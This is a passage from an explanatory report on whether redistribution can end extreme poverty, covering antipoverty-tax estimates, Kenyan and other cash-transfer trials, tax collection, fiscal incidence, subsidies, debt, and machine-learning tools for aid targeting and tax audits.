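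The required rate averages 70% but varies widely between countries. Madagascar would need 621%, Burundi 286% and Malawi 260%, while Ethiopia and Mali would need only about 2%. If all the low-income countries were one state with one tax, the rate would be under 15%, but they don't share tax revenue.

A country's income class is a poor guide to what it can afford. A 10% tax on income above $6.85 a day, which Fabre considers a realistic estimate of what governments can collect, would guarantee every Ethiopian $3.08 a day. In Nigeria, which the World Bank places in a higher income class, it would guarantee only $1.83, which is below the poverty line. Of the 23 countries where this tax would not end extreme poverty, only 13 are low-income.

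Madagascar is the most extreme case. Fabre projects average consumption there of $2.02 a day in 2030, so even a perfectly equal division would leave everyone below $2.15. But this projection is uncertain because it is based on a 2012 survey. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* uses a 2021 survey, which found 52% of people there extremely poor, while Fabre projects 72% for 2030, even after eight years of growth. Madagascar's national accounts also show twice as much consumption as the 2012 survey. When Fabre adds the missing consumption to the incomes of the richest 1%, the required rate falls from 621% to 32%. Madagascar may therefore be able, in principle, to end extreme poverty through its own redistribution.

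The same adjustment halves Nigeria's rate to about 10%. It makes no difference to the Democratic Republic of Congo or Burundi, where surveys already show more consumption than the national accounts do, so hidden incomes at the top are unlikely to change the result there.

### What the test leaves out

Fabre calls his estimates an upper bound on what these taxes could raise because he assumes that nobody avoids the tax or works less, and that collecting it costs nothing. These assumptions matter most when the tax rate is high. A trader who earns $10 a day and faces a 100% tax above $6.85 has no reason to earn, or report, more than $6.85. If all ten taxpayers in the very poor country responded this way, a tax that should raise $31.50 would raise nothing. They would hardly notice a 0.5% tax.

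The test also assumes that each poor person receives exactly enough to reach the poverty line. Ravallion notes that this would in effect tax the poor at 100% as well, since someone who earned a dollar more would lose a dollar of support. He also tested a universal basic income set at the poverty line and paid for by taxing people above $13 a day. Only 21 countries could fund it with a tax rate below 100%.

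Some omissions make countries look less able to pay than they are. Surveys tend to miss income at the top. Bolch and colleagues count only personal income tax, which leaves out resource rents, the revenue from minerals or oil beyond extraction costs and a normal profit. The test also ignores any extra output the transfers generate, such as when a farmer uses the money to buy a cow. But Ravallion suspects that, on balance, counting everything would make the poorest countries look even less able to pay, because their governments are also the worst placed to collect taxes and deliver payments.

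*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates payments that average 16% of a country's GDP, more than twice current aid, after allowing for officials' imperfect information. A few very poor countries raise that average, and in half of the 34 countries the cost is below 9% of GDP. India would need about 0.5%, Kenya 8%, Malawi 32% and the Democratic Republic of Congo 55%. In nine countries the cost exceeds total government revenue, and in the Democratic Republic of Congo it is nearly six times revenue.

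Governments have rarely raised taxes by close to 16% of GDP in a short time. In a sample of 18 countries studied by the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, tax revenue took about a century to rise from 8% to 25% of GDP. At that pace, the average country would need more than 90 years to raise enough.

### Where redistribution can replace growth

None of these errors changes the answer for countries at either end of the range. Pakistan and India could afford the true cost even if it were ten times what the antipoverty tax suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo would still need a rate above 300% if it had twice as much income to tax. For countries in between, such as Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, a different threshold or survey can change the answer.

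Many middle-income countries have enough income to end extreme poverty through redistribution alone, and the obstacle there is political. The poorest countries have too little income for this, so they need growth, money from abroad or both. Growth leaves them with fewer poor people to support and more income to tax.

Governments that cannot afford to close the gap can redistribute more cheaply. In the World Bank's *Fighting Poverty at Each Stage of Development*, Ravallion recommends giving poor people better access to credit, farmland, schooling and basic health care, which can also help the economy grow. He suggests paying people to work on public works programmes too. These need no means test if the wage is low enough, because only people without better options will apply.

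## Trials of cash transfers

The cost estimates so far assume that giving a poor family a dollar simply raises its spending by a dollar. But the family might work less, or it might buy a cow and earn more. Its neighbours might sell it more maize, or find that maize has become more expensive. Economists look for these effects in randomised trials, where a lottery decides which villages or households receive money. Because the choice is random, a large difference later between those who received money and those who did not is probably due to the money.

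### One payment of $1,000

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied a programme big enough to change a local economy. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of some 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, in rural western Kenya. This equalled three-quarters of a recipient household's annual spending. The money was sent by mobile phone in three instalments over eight months. Only families living under a thatched roof qualified, about a third of the total.

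The team sorted 653 villages into groups of neighbours and held a lottery in two stages. The first stage set the share of villages GiveDirectly would pay in each group, which was two-thirds in about half of the groups and one-third in the rest. The second stage picked the villages. Some shopkeepers in unpaid villages therefore had many paid villages nearby while others had few, and comparing them shows how far the money spread.

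About a year and a half after GiveDirectly's payments began, recipients were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, and so were households that had received nothing. The non-recipients' extra income came mainly from wages. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received payments and by 48% in villages that did not. For each dollar GiveDirectly handed out, output in the area rose by an estimated $2.50 over the following 29 months.

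The multiplier can exceed one because the same money is spent locally several times. Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent 93 cents of each dollar within about two years, including about 76 cents on goods and services produced in the area. If the people who earned those 76 cents spent the same share locally, they would spend 58 cents, the next earners would spend 44, and all the rounds together would come to about $3.20. The measured figure of $2.50 is lower, and its early part is imprecise because surveyors reached few households in the first months, when spending was probably highest.

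Almost none of this growth came from investment. Firms bought little new equipment, and no more new firms opened than in other areas. The team's tentative explanation is that businesses had idle time to fill. A typical business there is one person serving about two customers an hour, and a mill owner who waits all morning for someone to bring grain can grind twice as much without buying a second mill.

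### Twelve years, two years or all at once

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of paying cash transfers across 295 villages in the Kenyan counties of Siaya and Bomet. GiveDirectly paid every adult, rich or poor, in 195 villages, and the other 100 received nothing. Surveys were carried out in late 2019 and early 2020, when the three paid groups had received roughly the same total. The table compares businesses in the paid villages with those in the unpaid villages.

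| | Monthly for 12 years | Monthly for 2 years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| Payment per adult | $0.75 a day | $0.75 a day | about $500 |
| Number of businesses | +14% | +5% | +20% |
| Business revenue | +41% | +15% | +72% |
| Revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |

The 5% and 15% in the two-year column could be due to chance, as could the differences between the lump sum and the 12-year payments. But the lump sum's lead over the two-year payments in number of businesses and revenue is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same money therefore did much less for business when it came in small monthly amounts for two years.

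Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which some families could run a profitable business but cannot borrow to start one and have no good way to save. Suppose a shop costs $2,900 to open and a family gets $3,000, either at once or over two years. With the lump sum, the family can open the shop immediately. With the two-year payments, it would have to save nearly all the money and would open the shop just as the payments ended. A family sure of ten more years of payments would also have to save, but it would then have money to put into the shop for a decade. Families in the 12-year villages did raise their contributions to savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the pot, by about a fifth of what they received each year.

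The lump sum had weaker effects on some outcomes. All three kinds of payment reduced depression, but the lump sum reduced it only about half as much as the 12-year payments, perhaps because its recipients had taken risks with the money and had no more payments coming. Children's growth improved measurably only in the two-year villages. Some of the business growth also came with population growth, as the lump-sum villages ended up with 13% more households, many presumably drawn by the money.

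Faye and Niehaus have ties to GiveDirectly, so outside opinions are important here too. In OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who was not involved in the research, called the study "well-executed". The 12-year payments run until about 2030, so later surveys could still find different results.

### Fewer infant deaths

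Researchers later returned to the first trial's villages and took a census of more than 100,000 births. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that among recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before age one fell by 48%, or about 19 per thousand births, and deaths before age five fell by 45%.

Choices about pregnancy cannot explain this large fall in infant deaths. Births rose by 10% for a while, and the women who chose to have babies after getting money may have been healthier or better off, but deaths fell most among babies whose mothers were already pregnant before they knew about the payments. Recipients' infants also did not have a lower death rate before the programme.

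Walker and colleagues trace the effect to care around the time of birth. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a reduction of about half. Deaths from birth complications and other causes in the first weeks of life fell by 75%.

The benefit disappeared if a family's last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy, because by then the family had spent most of the money. A lump sum paid on an arbitrary date will miss most births. Monthly payments would always arrive near a birth, though in smaller amounts, and nobody has tested whether they would save as many children.

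The families whose babies benefited most had the smallest gains in consumption. In a poverty count, which is based only on consumption, they would appear to be the families the programme helped least.

### Outside Kenya

Kenya has a stable government and a mobile-money network that reaches almost every household, so results from trials there might not apply elsewhere. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. Every programme had a randomly chosen comparison group and set no conditions on how people used the money. Ten of 13 outcomes improved clearly, among them consumption, income, school enrolment, psychological well-being and children's height for their age. The effects were similar in rural and urban areas and in poorer and less poor countries. Journals favour striking results, which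 could inflate these averages, so the review included unpublished papers to limit the bias.

There is much less evidence from places with weak states. In 2021 the Belgian charity Eight began paying everyone in a village near tin mines in Maniema, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each adult received $20 a month for two years and each child $10, paid to the child's mother where possible. The payments averaged about 47 cents per person a day at market exchange rates. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a research institute in Antwerp, compared the village with another nearby.

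*Unconditional Cash Transfers (UCT) in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Gobbers and Muller, 2022) compares a village of 277 people that received cash with a village of 114 that did not. The paid village was not chosen at random, and a survey before the first payment found that the two already differed. The share of adults with no schooling was twice as high in the unpaid village, and sugar cost three times as much there. With only one village on each side, the study cannot separate the effect of the money from anything else that happened to either village during the two years studied.

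After the two-year programme, IPIS's *Unconditional Cash Transfers (UCT) in the DRC* describes more metal roofs and solar panels in the village that received cash, along with new livestock and fishponds, and fish in the daily diet. In that village, 83% of people felt healthy or very healthy, compared with 53% in the other village. Some miners had moved into other work a year into the programme, but the change did not last. Their equipment did change, and by the end more than 70% of the miners wore rubber boots at work.

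IPIS studied a second village more carefully, matching its residents with similar people elsewhere. Its *Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on socio-economic and subjective well-being* reports that, partway through the payments, 70% of those surveyed had improved their homes, debts were lower and many more people had started small businesses. Neither study yet shows which effects last a few years after the payments end.

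IPIS also picked the area because it had been peaceful for years. The best Congolese evidence for places that are not peaceful is a randomised trial in which aid agencies gave vouchers worth $55 to $90 per household to people who had fled fighting. *The effects of vouchers for essential household items on child health* reports better mental health among adults, no added tension in the community and no effect on children's physical health. *Cash-like vouchers improve psychological well-being of vulnerable and displaced persons* (2025) reports that the psychological gains lasted beyond the short term.

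Even in the capital, Kinshasa, a cash programme paid families irregularly over nine months, and some were still waiting for the last instalment when surveyors returned. Many others had dropped out of the study by then, so UNICEF's *The Impact of the Cash Transfer Intervention in the Commune of Nsele* (2024) warns against generalising from the results.

### Whether recipients work less

Total working hours did not fall in either the $1,000 trial or the basic income trial, although recipients could afford to work less and some voters assume that they do. In the $1,000 trial, recipient households worked about an hour a week more than they otherwise would have, on a base of 63 hours, a difference small enough to be chance. In the basic income trial, total hours did not change, even among people promised 12 years' income. Adults there moved from farm labour for other people to self-employment,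 often in small shops, and wages for hired labour rose.

Crosta and colleagues find that, across all the programmes, cash made people more likely to work. The effect on hours worked was positive but uncertain. Many poor people want to work more but lack the money for bus fare or for stock to sell.

The only large fall in working hours in these trials was among women around childbirth, and it came with fewer infant deaths. Counting this fall as a drawback of cash transfers would require explaining what the women should have been doing instead.

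Drinking is a related worry. Recipients in the basic income trial did not report drinking more, and they were less likely than people in villages that received no payments to report seeing neighbours drinking every day.

### Whether prices rise

If everyone in a village has more money and the shops have no more goods, prices go up and the gain shrinks. To check for this, Egger and colleagues collected the prices of 70 products in all 61 markets in the area every month for more than two years. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even in the months when the most money arrived.

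Conditions in Siaya favoured that result because a national highway runs through it, so traders could easily restock. In its most isolated markets, prices of perishable and bulky goods rose by 0.2% to 0.3%. Some trials elsewhere found more inflation. A Mexican programme raised prices noticeably in remote villages, and one in the Philippines raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%. The basic income trial collected prices only once, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise or fall.

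Cash transfers can raise the price of land because, unlike maize, more of it can't be brought in from elsewhere. Landowners in the basic income villages thought their land was worth 15% to 20% more than it would have been without the transfers. These are guesses, since few plots are sold there, and part of the rise reflects new buildings. But if they are roughly right, a family buying its first field would pay some of its transfer to existing landowners through the higher price.

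### From villages to countries

The $1,000 trial reached roughly 45,000 people, about one for every 18,000 extremely poor people in the world.

The trial was realistic in that, at their peak, the payments came to about 16% of annual output in the paid villages, the same as the average share of GDP that Sahoo and colleagues' worldwide scheme would pay out. But they came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's output, so shopkeepers in Siaya could restock from the rest of the country, where nothing had changed. If every village in Kenya received money in the same year, shopkeepers everywhere would need to restock at once, more goods would have to come from abroad, and the shilling's exchange rate would start to matter.

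The money also came from foreign donors. If the Kenyan government raised it by taxing other Kenyans, those taxpayers would have less to spend, and the $2.50 would shrink. A national scheme also could not draw new arrivals from unpaid villages, because every village would be paid.

The effect of annual payments on prices is also uncertain. A mill owner can meet one year's extra demand by using the mill's idle time, but demand that returns every year will use up that time, and owners must then invest or raise prices. They may well invest, since steady customers make a second mill worth buying. The number of non-farm businesses rose by a quarter in the 44 villages promised payments for 12 years, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

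The trials' findings about how families use money should hold at a larger scale far better than their findings about markets. Crosta and colleagues found similar behaviour in 34 countries, and a mother's reasons for resting before a birth do not depend on how many other villages get paid. So the trials are good evidence that hundreds of millions of recipients would eat better and keep working, but weak evidence that each dollar would add $2.50 to a national economy or that prices would stay flat. Kharas and colleagues propose a national trial that would test these effects on the economy and prices.

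### What remains after the payments stop

How long donors would have to keep paying depends on how much more recipients earn once the money stops.

The two Kenyan trials found very different effects on income. In the first, recipient households were earning $136 more a year in PPP dollars about a year after the last instalment. That is about nine cents per person a day in an average household, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second, average household income in the unpaid villages was about $210 a month, and lump-sum recipients' income was higher by half that amount nearly two years after they received the money. This gain is roughly 70 cents per person a day, enough to lift someone from $1.50 to the $2.15 poverty line.

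The second trial paid more per household, around $3,000 in PPP dollars compared with $1,871 in the first, and it paid every adult in the village. Its figure is also less certain, because business income varies widely and a few thriving shops can raise the average a lot. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, though they were still somewhat better off on hunger, sickness and depression.

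If people escape poverty by opening shops, and opening a shop takes a minimum amount of money, large payments should do far more per dollar than small ones. Crosta and colleagues found instead that effects rise roughly in proportion to the amount, though they call this a weak test because the minimum may differ from place to place. They also found that monthly payments, once finished, leave people about as well off as a lump sum does. This fits poorly with the Kenyan comparison, but the Kenyan survey took place just before the two-year payments ended.

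Crosta and colleagues give two accounts of whether the gains from cash transfers fade. In one passage, they report that gains in consumption shrink modestly after two years while gains in assets hold. In another, they detect no fading of consumption gains. The safest reading is that any fading over the first few years is slow. Few of the studies follow people for more than four years. Leight, Hirvonen and Zafar, in *The Effectiveness of Cash and Cash Plus Interventions on Livelihoods Outcomes*, likewise regard the short-term fall in poverty as well established and the long-term evidence as less clear.

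The benefits of cash transfers outlast the payments. Recipients keep better houses and more livestock, and they usually earn more for at least a couple of years. But much of the extra output in Siaya came from people with spare time serving more customers, and it will last only as long as the customers have money. GiveDirectly itself accepts that cash alone will not end extreme poverty, because countries also need health care, roads and working institutions.

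So sharing alone could end extreme poverty only if donors budget to pay every year. Any lasting rise in recipients' earnings would reduce the amount donors need to give, but the trials are not yet enough to predict when payments could stop.

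## Why governments redistribute less than they could

Pakistan could in theory end extreme poverty by 2030 with an antipoverty tax of 0.3% on incomes above roughly the US poverty line. But its taxes and benefits leave most poor Pakistanis with less cash than they earned. According to Dawn's *Sales tax ‘largest’ contributor to inequality, poverty* (2025), a World Bank study of the 2019 budget year found that only the poorest tenth of the population came out ahead, by 1.2% of income, while the second-poorest tenth lost 1.8%. To redistribute more, a government has to collect the money, get it to the right people, win political support and pay its creditors, and poor countries have trouble with all of these.

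### Collecting taxes

Low-income countries typically collect 10% to 20% of GDP in taxes, while high-income countries average about 40%, according to *Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?* (Besley and Persson, 2014). The gap remains in more recent OECD data, in which taxes were about 16% of GDP for 38 African countries in 2023 and 34% for OECD members. According to the World Bank's *Distributional Impacts of Policy* page, 74% of low-income countries collect less than 15% of GDP, the level the Bank associates with having enough to invest in people and infrastructure.

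Poor countries collect a smaller share of income in tax than rich countries, even though their top income tax rates are about the same, because much less of the income is within the tax office's reach. A supermarket has a bank account, a payroll and suppliers who keep their own records, so an inspector can check its books against theirs. A woman who sells tomatoes by the road has none of these, and in many poor countries most workers are, like her, in the informal economy.

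Hidden income makes the antipoverty tax much harder to collect than the calculation suggests. Suppose a government needs 10% of all income above the threshold, but its officials can see only a third of that income. It must then tax that third at 30%, which triples what people save by hiding their income. Besley and Persson expect reported income to fall sharply when a government with a large informal economy raises taxes.

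Rich countries solved the problem of collecting income tax largely by making employers withhold it from wages. Among the countries with records in Besley and Persson's century-long sample, the share that withheld income tax from pay doubled during the Second World War. Tax revenue jumped in both world wars and did not fall back afterwards.

Besley and Persson treat fiscal capacity as an investment. A land registry or a trained corps of auditors costs money now and brings in revenue for decades. A ruling party that expects to lose office soon has little reason to build a tax system for its rivals. Foreign aid may also weaken the motive to build one. Aid averaged around 10% of national income in low-income countries between 1962 and 2006, often more than those countries raised in taxes, though Besley and Persson know of no convincing proof that it lowers tax revenue. The evidence on oil and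 minerals is somewhat better. One study they cite found that governments that depend more on resource rents collect less in other taxes.

Growth makes more income taxable, but a government still has to act to tax it. India kept raising its income-tax exemptions as incomes rose, so revenue from the tax stayed at about 0.5% of GDP for two decades after 1986. China's tax revenue depended on state firms, whose share of the economy was shrinking, so it fell between 1978 and 1994. It rose after a major reform in 1994.

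Across 86 countries, the difference in tax revenue between rich and poor countries largely disappears once Besley and Persson control for corruption, the security of property, limits on rulers' power, ethnic divisions and past wars. They warn against interpreting this as causal, since countries that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. But the result suggests that institutions matter as well as income, and institutions change slowly.

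### Who pays and who gains

Poor countries rely on taxes they can collect from a few large sellers, mainly value-added tax (VAT) and duties on goods such as fuel. Poor people pay these taxes whenever they shop, and whether they get the money back depends on how the government spends it.

The Commitment to Equity Institute, directed by Tulane University economist Nora Lustig, developed a standard way to measure how taxes and public spending affect poverty. Researchers start with what each household earns, subtract income tax, add cash transfers, subtract VAT and other taxes on goods, add subsidies, and finally add the value of free schooling and health care. They can count the poor again after each step.

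The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Poverty and Distributional Impacts of Fiscal Policy in Kenya* (2025) applies this method to a 2022 survey of 17,894 households, using the national poverty line. In the table, the poverty gap is the average shortfall below the poverty line across the whole population, as a percentage of the line.

| Stage, Kenya 2022 | Poverty rate | Poverty gap |
|---|---|---|
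| Before taxes and transfers | 39.6% | 10.4% |
| After income taxes | 40.5% | 10.7% |
| After cash transfers | 39.8% | 10.1% |
| After VAT, duties and subsidies | 42.3% | 11.0% |

Income taxes pushed 0.9% of Kenyans below the poverty line, and cash transfers lifted 0.7% above it. Taxes on goods, less subsidies, then raised the poverty rate by another 2.5 percentage points. Overall, the rate rose by 2.7 points, or about 1.4 million people.

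The text of the Kenyan study says the poverty gap was also higher after cash transfers than before any taxes, but its figures show a fall from 10.4% to 10.1%. The transfers seem to help very poor people, while income taxes reach people near the poverty line.

Kenya's official poverty rate for 2022 was 39.8%. It compares what families spend at shop prices, tax included, with a poverty line that also reflects shop prices, so the 42.3% is not a better estimate of how many Kenyans are poor. The useful figure is the change in the poverty rate from stage to stage.

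In cash alone, nine of Kenya's ten income groups paid in more than they got back, and only the poorest tenth gained. Most households gained once free schooling and health care were counted as income. The whole system lowered Kenya's Gini index from 40.1 to 35.5, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 100 means one person has it all. Free schooling and health care accounted for nearly half of that fall.

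Families cannot buy food with a school place, however. Researchers usually value public services such as schooling at what they cost the government, so an hour in a crowded classroom with an absent teacher counts as much as a good lesson that costs the same.

Taxes and benefits can reduce inequality while increasing poverty. Suppose the poverty line is $3.00 a day. A porter earns $3.10 and pays 20 cents more in taxes than they receive in benefits, a net loss of 6%. A lawyer earns $30 and has a net loss of $6, or 20%. The lawyer's income falls from nearly ten times the porter's to about eight times, but the porter is now below the poverty line.

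Taxes and transfers often increase poverty in poorer countries. *Fiscal Policy, Income Redistribution, and Poverty Reduction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Lustig, 2017) covers 29 countries around 2010. The state reduced inequality in all of them, but extreme poverty was higher after taxes and transfers in Ethiopia, Ghana, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Tanzania and Uganda. Lustig calls consumption taxes the main cause. *Reproducibility package for Taxes, Spending And Equity* (Bachas, Sosa and Wai-Poi, 2025) extends the comparison to 96 countries. Poverty rose in every low-income country in its data and in most middle-income ones.

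Estimates for the same country can differ. Ethiopia is one of Lustig's six, but the Kenyan study counts it among the countries where the state reduces poverty. The state's net effect on poverty there is probably close to zero, and the two studies use different years.

The method may make the results look worse than they are. It leaves out roads, courts and police, because nobody can say how much each household uses them, and it ignores how people would behave without the taxes. The studies show that poor people usually receive less in cash than they pay in tax, but not that they would be better off without the state.

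Cutting taxes on goods would do little about this. The Kenyan study estimates that raising or lowering VAT by two percentage points would hardly change the poverty rate but would change revenue a lot, because richer people spend more and pay most of the tax. Suppose a poor woman spends $2 a day and a rich man spends $20, and both pay 10% in VAT. The tax raises $2.20. If the government gives the woman $1, she is 80 cents better off than with no tax or payment, and $1.20 is left for everything else.

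In Bolivia and Uruguay, households pay between 10% and 20% of their earnings in taxes on goods, but the poorest tenth get considerably more back in income support, according to the World Bank's *In many countries, taxes and transfers make the poor poorer*. Transfers reduce inequality more than taxes do in most of the world. *Government Redistribution and Development* (2023), which covers 151 countries, estimates that taxes alone reduce inequality by about 2% in the average country and transfers by about 20%.

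Most poor countries spend very little on transfers. The World Bank puts social protection other than pensions at about 1% of GDP in low-income countries. The payments described in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* would average 16% of GDP.

### Getting payments to the right people

About 60 cents of every dollar that governments spend on cash transfers reaches the poorest 40% of households, according to the World Bank. The rest goes to better-off people, but an equal payment to everyone would give the poorest 40% only 40 cents.

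Some of the loss occurs because governments use people's roofs and appliances to guess who is poor, and some because lists of recipients are out of date. In Kenya, two of the main cash programmes, one for orphans and one for dry northern areas, still pay some families who are no longer poor. The Kenyan study recommends periodically rechecking whether recipients are still poor.

Payments that reach the right people can also lose value over time. Kenya has hardly raised its cash benefits in about ten years. If prices rise by 6% a year, a payment frozen for ten years loses over 40% of its buying power.

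Officials who handle the money can also steal it. India's rural employment scheme pays poor households for manual work on public projects such as ponds and roads. Wages used to pass through several people before reaching the worker, and officials could invent workers or pay real ones less than the records showed.

The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with cards tied to workers' fingerprints. Workers used the cards to prove their identity to a local bank agent, who paid them directly. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. *Building State Capacity* (2016) compares areas that had the cards with areas still waiting for them. The trial was one of the largest randomised trials of any government programme, and the state ran the programme with its own staff.

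The state introduced the cards slowly, and after two years only about half of the payments in the areas with cards used them. Even so, theft and other losses in the employment scheme fell from about 31% of spending to 18%. Workers received about a quarter more in wages while the government spent no more, so most of the gain was money that officials had been keeping. Workers also got their pay sooner and spent less time collecting it. The time they saved was worth about as much as the cards cost the government.

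Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's later trial in the state of Jharkhand, reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), is less encouraging. It covered 15 million people who received subsidised grain. Requiring a fingerprint check did not reduce theft on its own, and it cut the grain received by people who had not yet linked an identity number to their ration card by about 10%. When the state later used the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell a great deal, but so did the amount that honest families received.

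The Andhra Pradesh government aimed to improve how people got paid and let them collect money without a card while the system was new, whereas Jharkhand aimed to save money and made the check compulsory. A government that treats a missing record as proof of fraud will shut out the people least likely to have one. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns that other governments may struggle to do what Andhra Pradesh did.

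### Why better-off people keep their subsidies

Countries at every income level spend an average of 2.5% to 3% of GDP on energy and farm subsidies, according to the World Bank, but only about 20% of that money reaches the poorest 40% of households. A petrol subsidy pays by the litre, so a family with two cars gets far more than a family that takes the bus. In Pakistan, the richest fifth receives 34% of subsidy spending.

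Zambia's fuel and energy subsidies cost 2.4% of GDP at their peak. *Assessing the impact of fuel subsidies on the poor and vulnerable* (Kalikeka, Mwiya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing them and doubling the government's cash transfer from 200 to 400 kwacha would cut poverty by 1.5 percentage points. The gain is modest for a country where nearly half the population is extremely poor, but it would require no new revenue.

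Fuel subsidies survive partly because they are easy to see and deliver. Drivers notice the price at the pump every week, and a ministry can hold it down without a list of poor households. If the government promises cash to replace the subsidy, people have to trust that the cash will come. The people who lose most from the change tend to live in cities, where protests are easy to organise.

Rich people also have more say over policy. In a standard economic model, the voter in the middle of the income range decides how much to tax. Where a few people are very rich, average income is well above the middle voter's, so most voters gain from taxing everyone at the same rate and sharing the money equally. The model therefore predicts more redistribution in more unequal countries. Besley and Persson point out that average household income in the United States is about $70,000, while the middle household's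 is about $50,000. The model implies that the United States should have some of the highest taxes among rich countries, but it has some of the lowest.

In many low-income countries, voters have even less control. Around 2000, only 7% of the poorest third of countries had the strongest legal limits on their rulers, compared with about 40% of the rest. Wealthy groups in poor countries often hold power through the army, a ruling family or a dominant party. They use private schools and clinics, so they have little reason to pay for public ones.

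Elite control is only part of the explanation. Among Lustig's 29 countries, the more unequal ones spend a larger share of GDP on social programmes. South Africa is the most unequal of the 29 and one of the two that redistribute most. Its taxes and transfers cut poverty by about 11 percentage points, and its child grant reaches 63% of children.

Brazil's Bolsa Família has lasted since 2003, when the government began paying poor families each month on condition that their children attend school and have health checks. According to the Kenyan study, it reached 20.8 million families in 2024, about a quarter of Brazilians, at a cost of around 3.1% of the federal budget. In 2017 it reduced the number of extremely poor people by more than 25%. President Jair Bolsonaro, an opponent of the party that founded it, renamed the programme in 2021 but kept making the payments, and his successor restored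 the old name. The programme has recipients in every municipality, so no party could easily abolish it.

In 2024 Kenya's government proposed a finance bill that would have raised about $2.7 billion in new taxes. Young Kenyans led nationwide protests, some of which the police met with live fire, and the president withdrew the bill after parliament had passed it. The protesters had several grievances, including corruption. But most Kenyans already paid more to the state than they received in cash, so they had reason to expect the same from higher taxes. The government might have met less resistance if it had first raised cash benefits, which it had not done for a decade.

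### Interest payments

Kenya wanted the money partly because of its debt. Its budget for the year to June 2026 set aside about 1.1 trillion shillings for interest, roughly a third of expected revenue. A finance minister who misses an interest payment may lose access to loans the next month, but faces no such deadline for raising a frozen cash benefit, so governments hold back spending on benefits first.

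Kenya's situation is common. In *A World of Debt* (2025), the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, counted 61 developing countries that spent at least a tenth of government revenue on interest in 2024. It reports that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or on education. Mawejje's *Fiscal Vulnerabilities in Low-Income Countries* (2024) reports that government debt in the 26 poorest countries reached 72% of GDP in 2023, an 18-year high. Nearly half of those countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

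Developing countries together paid $921 billion in net interest in 2024, three times the estimated yearly cost of ending extreme poverty. This comparison overstates the case for debt relief, because most of that interest comes from larger economies such as Brazil and India, and much of it goes to their own banks and savers, who would lose money if it were cancelled. Some of the borrowing also paid for schools and roads that poor people use.

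Interest is a more direct obstacle for the poorest countries, which have little revenue to begin with. A government that spends a fifth of its revenue on interest has to raise taxes by a quarter to spend as much on everything else as it would have without the debt. Kenya tried to raise taxes for a similar reason in 2024.

### What AI can ease

AI is most useful where a government lacks information. In 2020, Togo wanted to pay people who had lost work in the pandemic, but it had no list of poor households and could not send out surveyors during the outbreak. Its programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital, identified by the jobs they had listed when registering to vote. For rural areas, it used one AI program to pick out the poorest districts from satellite images and another to estimate how poor each phone user was from patterns in their calls, texts and mobile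 data use.

Researchers had trained the second program on a telephone survey of thousands of people's living standards. Poorer people tended to use their phones differently, and the program learned those differences well enough to rank everyone else. The government then used funds from GiveDirectly to send money to the phones of people the program ranked as poorest.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with alternatives for Togo. Targeting by phone data wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than paying by region or occupation would have, but 9% to 35% more than using a full register of households, which Togo did not have. So phone data is a good substitute when a government has nothing better and must act quickly, though it misses people who have no phone.

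In Afghanistan, a 2023 study by Aiken, Blumenstock and two colleagues found that phone records identified the very poorest households nearly as well as surveys of their wealth or spending. In Togo, the same researchers tried to use phone data to measure whether Novissi had helped. Surveys showed that recipients ate better and felt less distressed, but the phone data showed no change. Phone data can therefore be used to identify who is poor, but not to detect when somebody has become less poor. This is a problem for a permanent programme, since families keep moving in and out of poverty. Such a programme also has time to register every household, which in Togo would cost far less than the errors from relying on satellite images.

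AI has done worse so far at collecting taxes. In Senegal, the tax authority let its inspectors choose half of one year's audits and a scoring formula choose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula had chosen than the ones they had chosen themselves, and that the formula's audits uncovered 89% less evasion. The inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the records, and a more advanced machine-learning model would have done only somewhat better than the formula.

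*Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model accurately identified fake firms in India from their tax returns. These firms exist only to issue false invoices, and when inspectors went to their addresses, they often found no firm there. But using the model did not lead the tax department to cancel more registrations or recover more money, partly because its procedures gave officials no good way to act on the results.

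Both tests used much simpler systems than current AI. Today's models can read invoices, bank statements and handwritten ledgers, so they might detect what Senegal's formula missed. But in an informal economy those records often don't exist, and someone would still have to visit the firm and make it pay.

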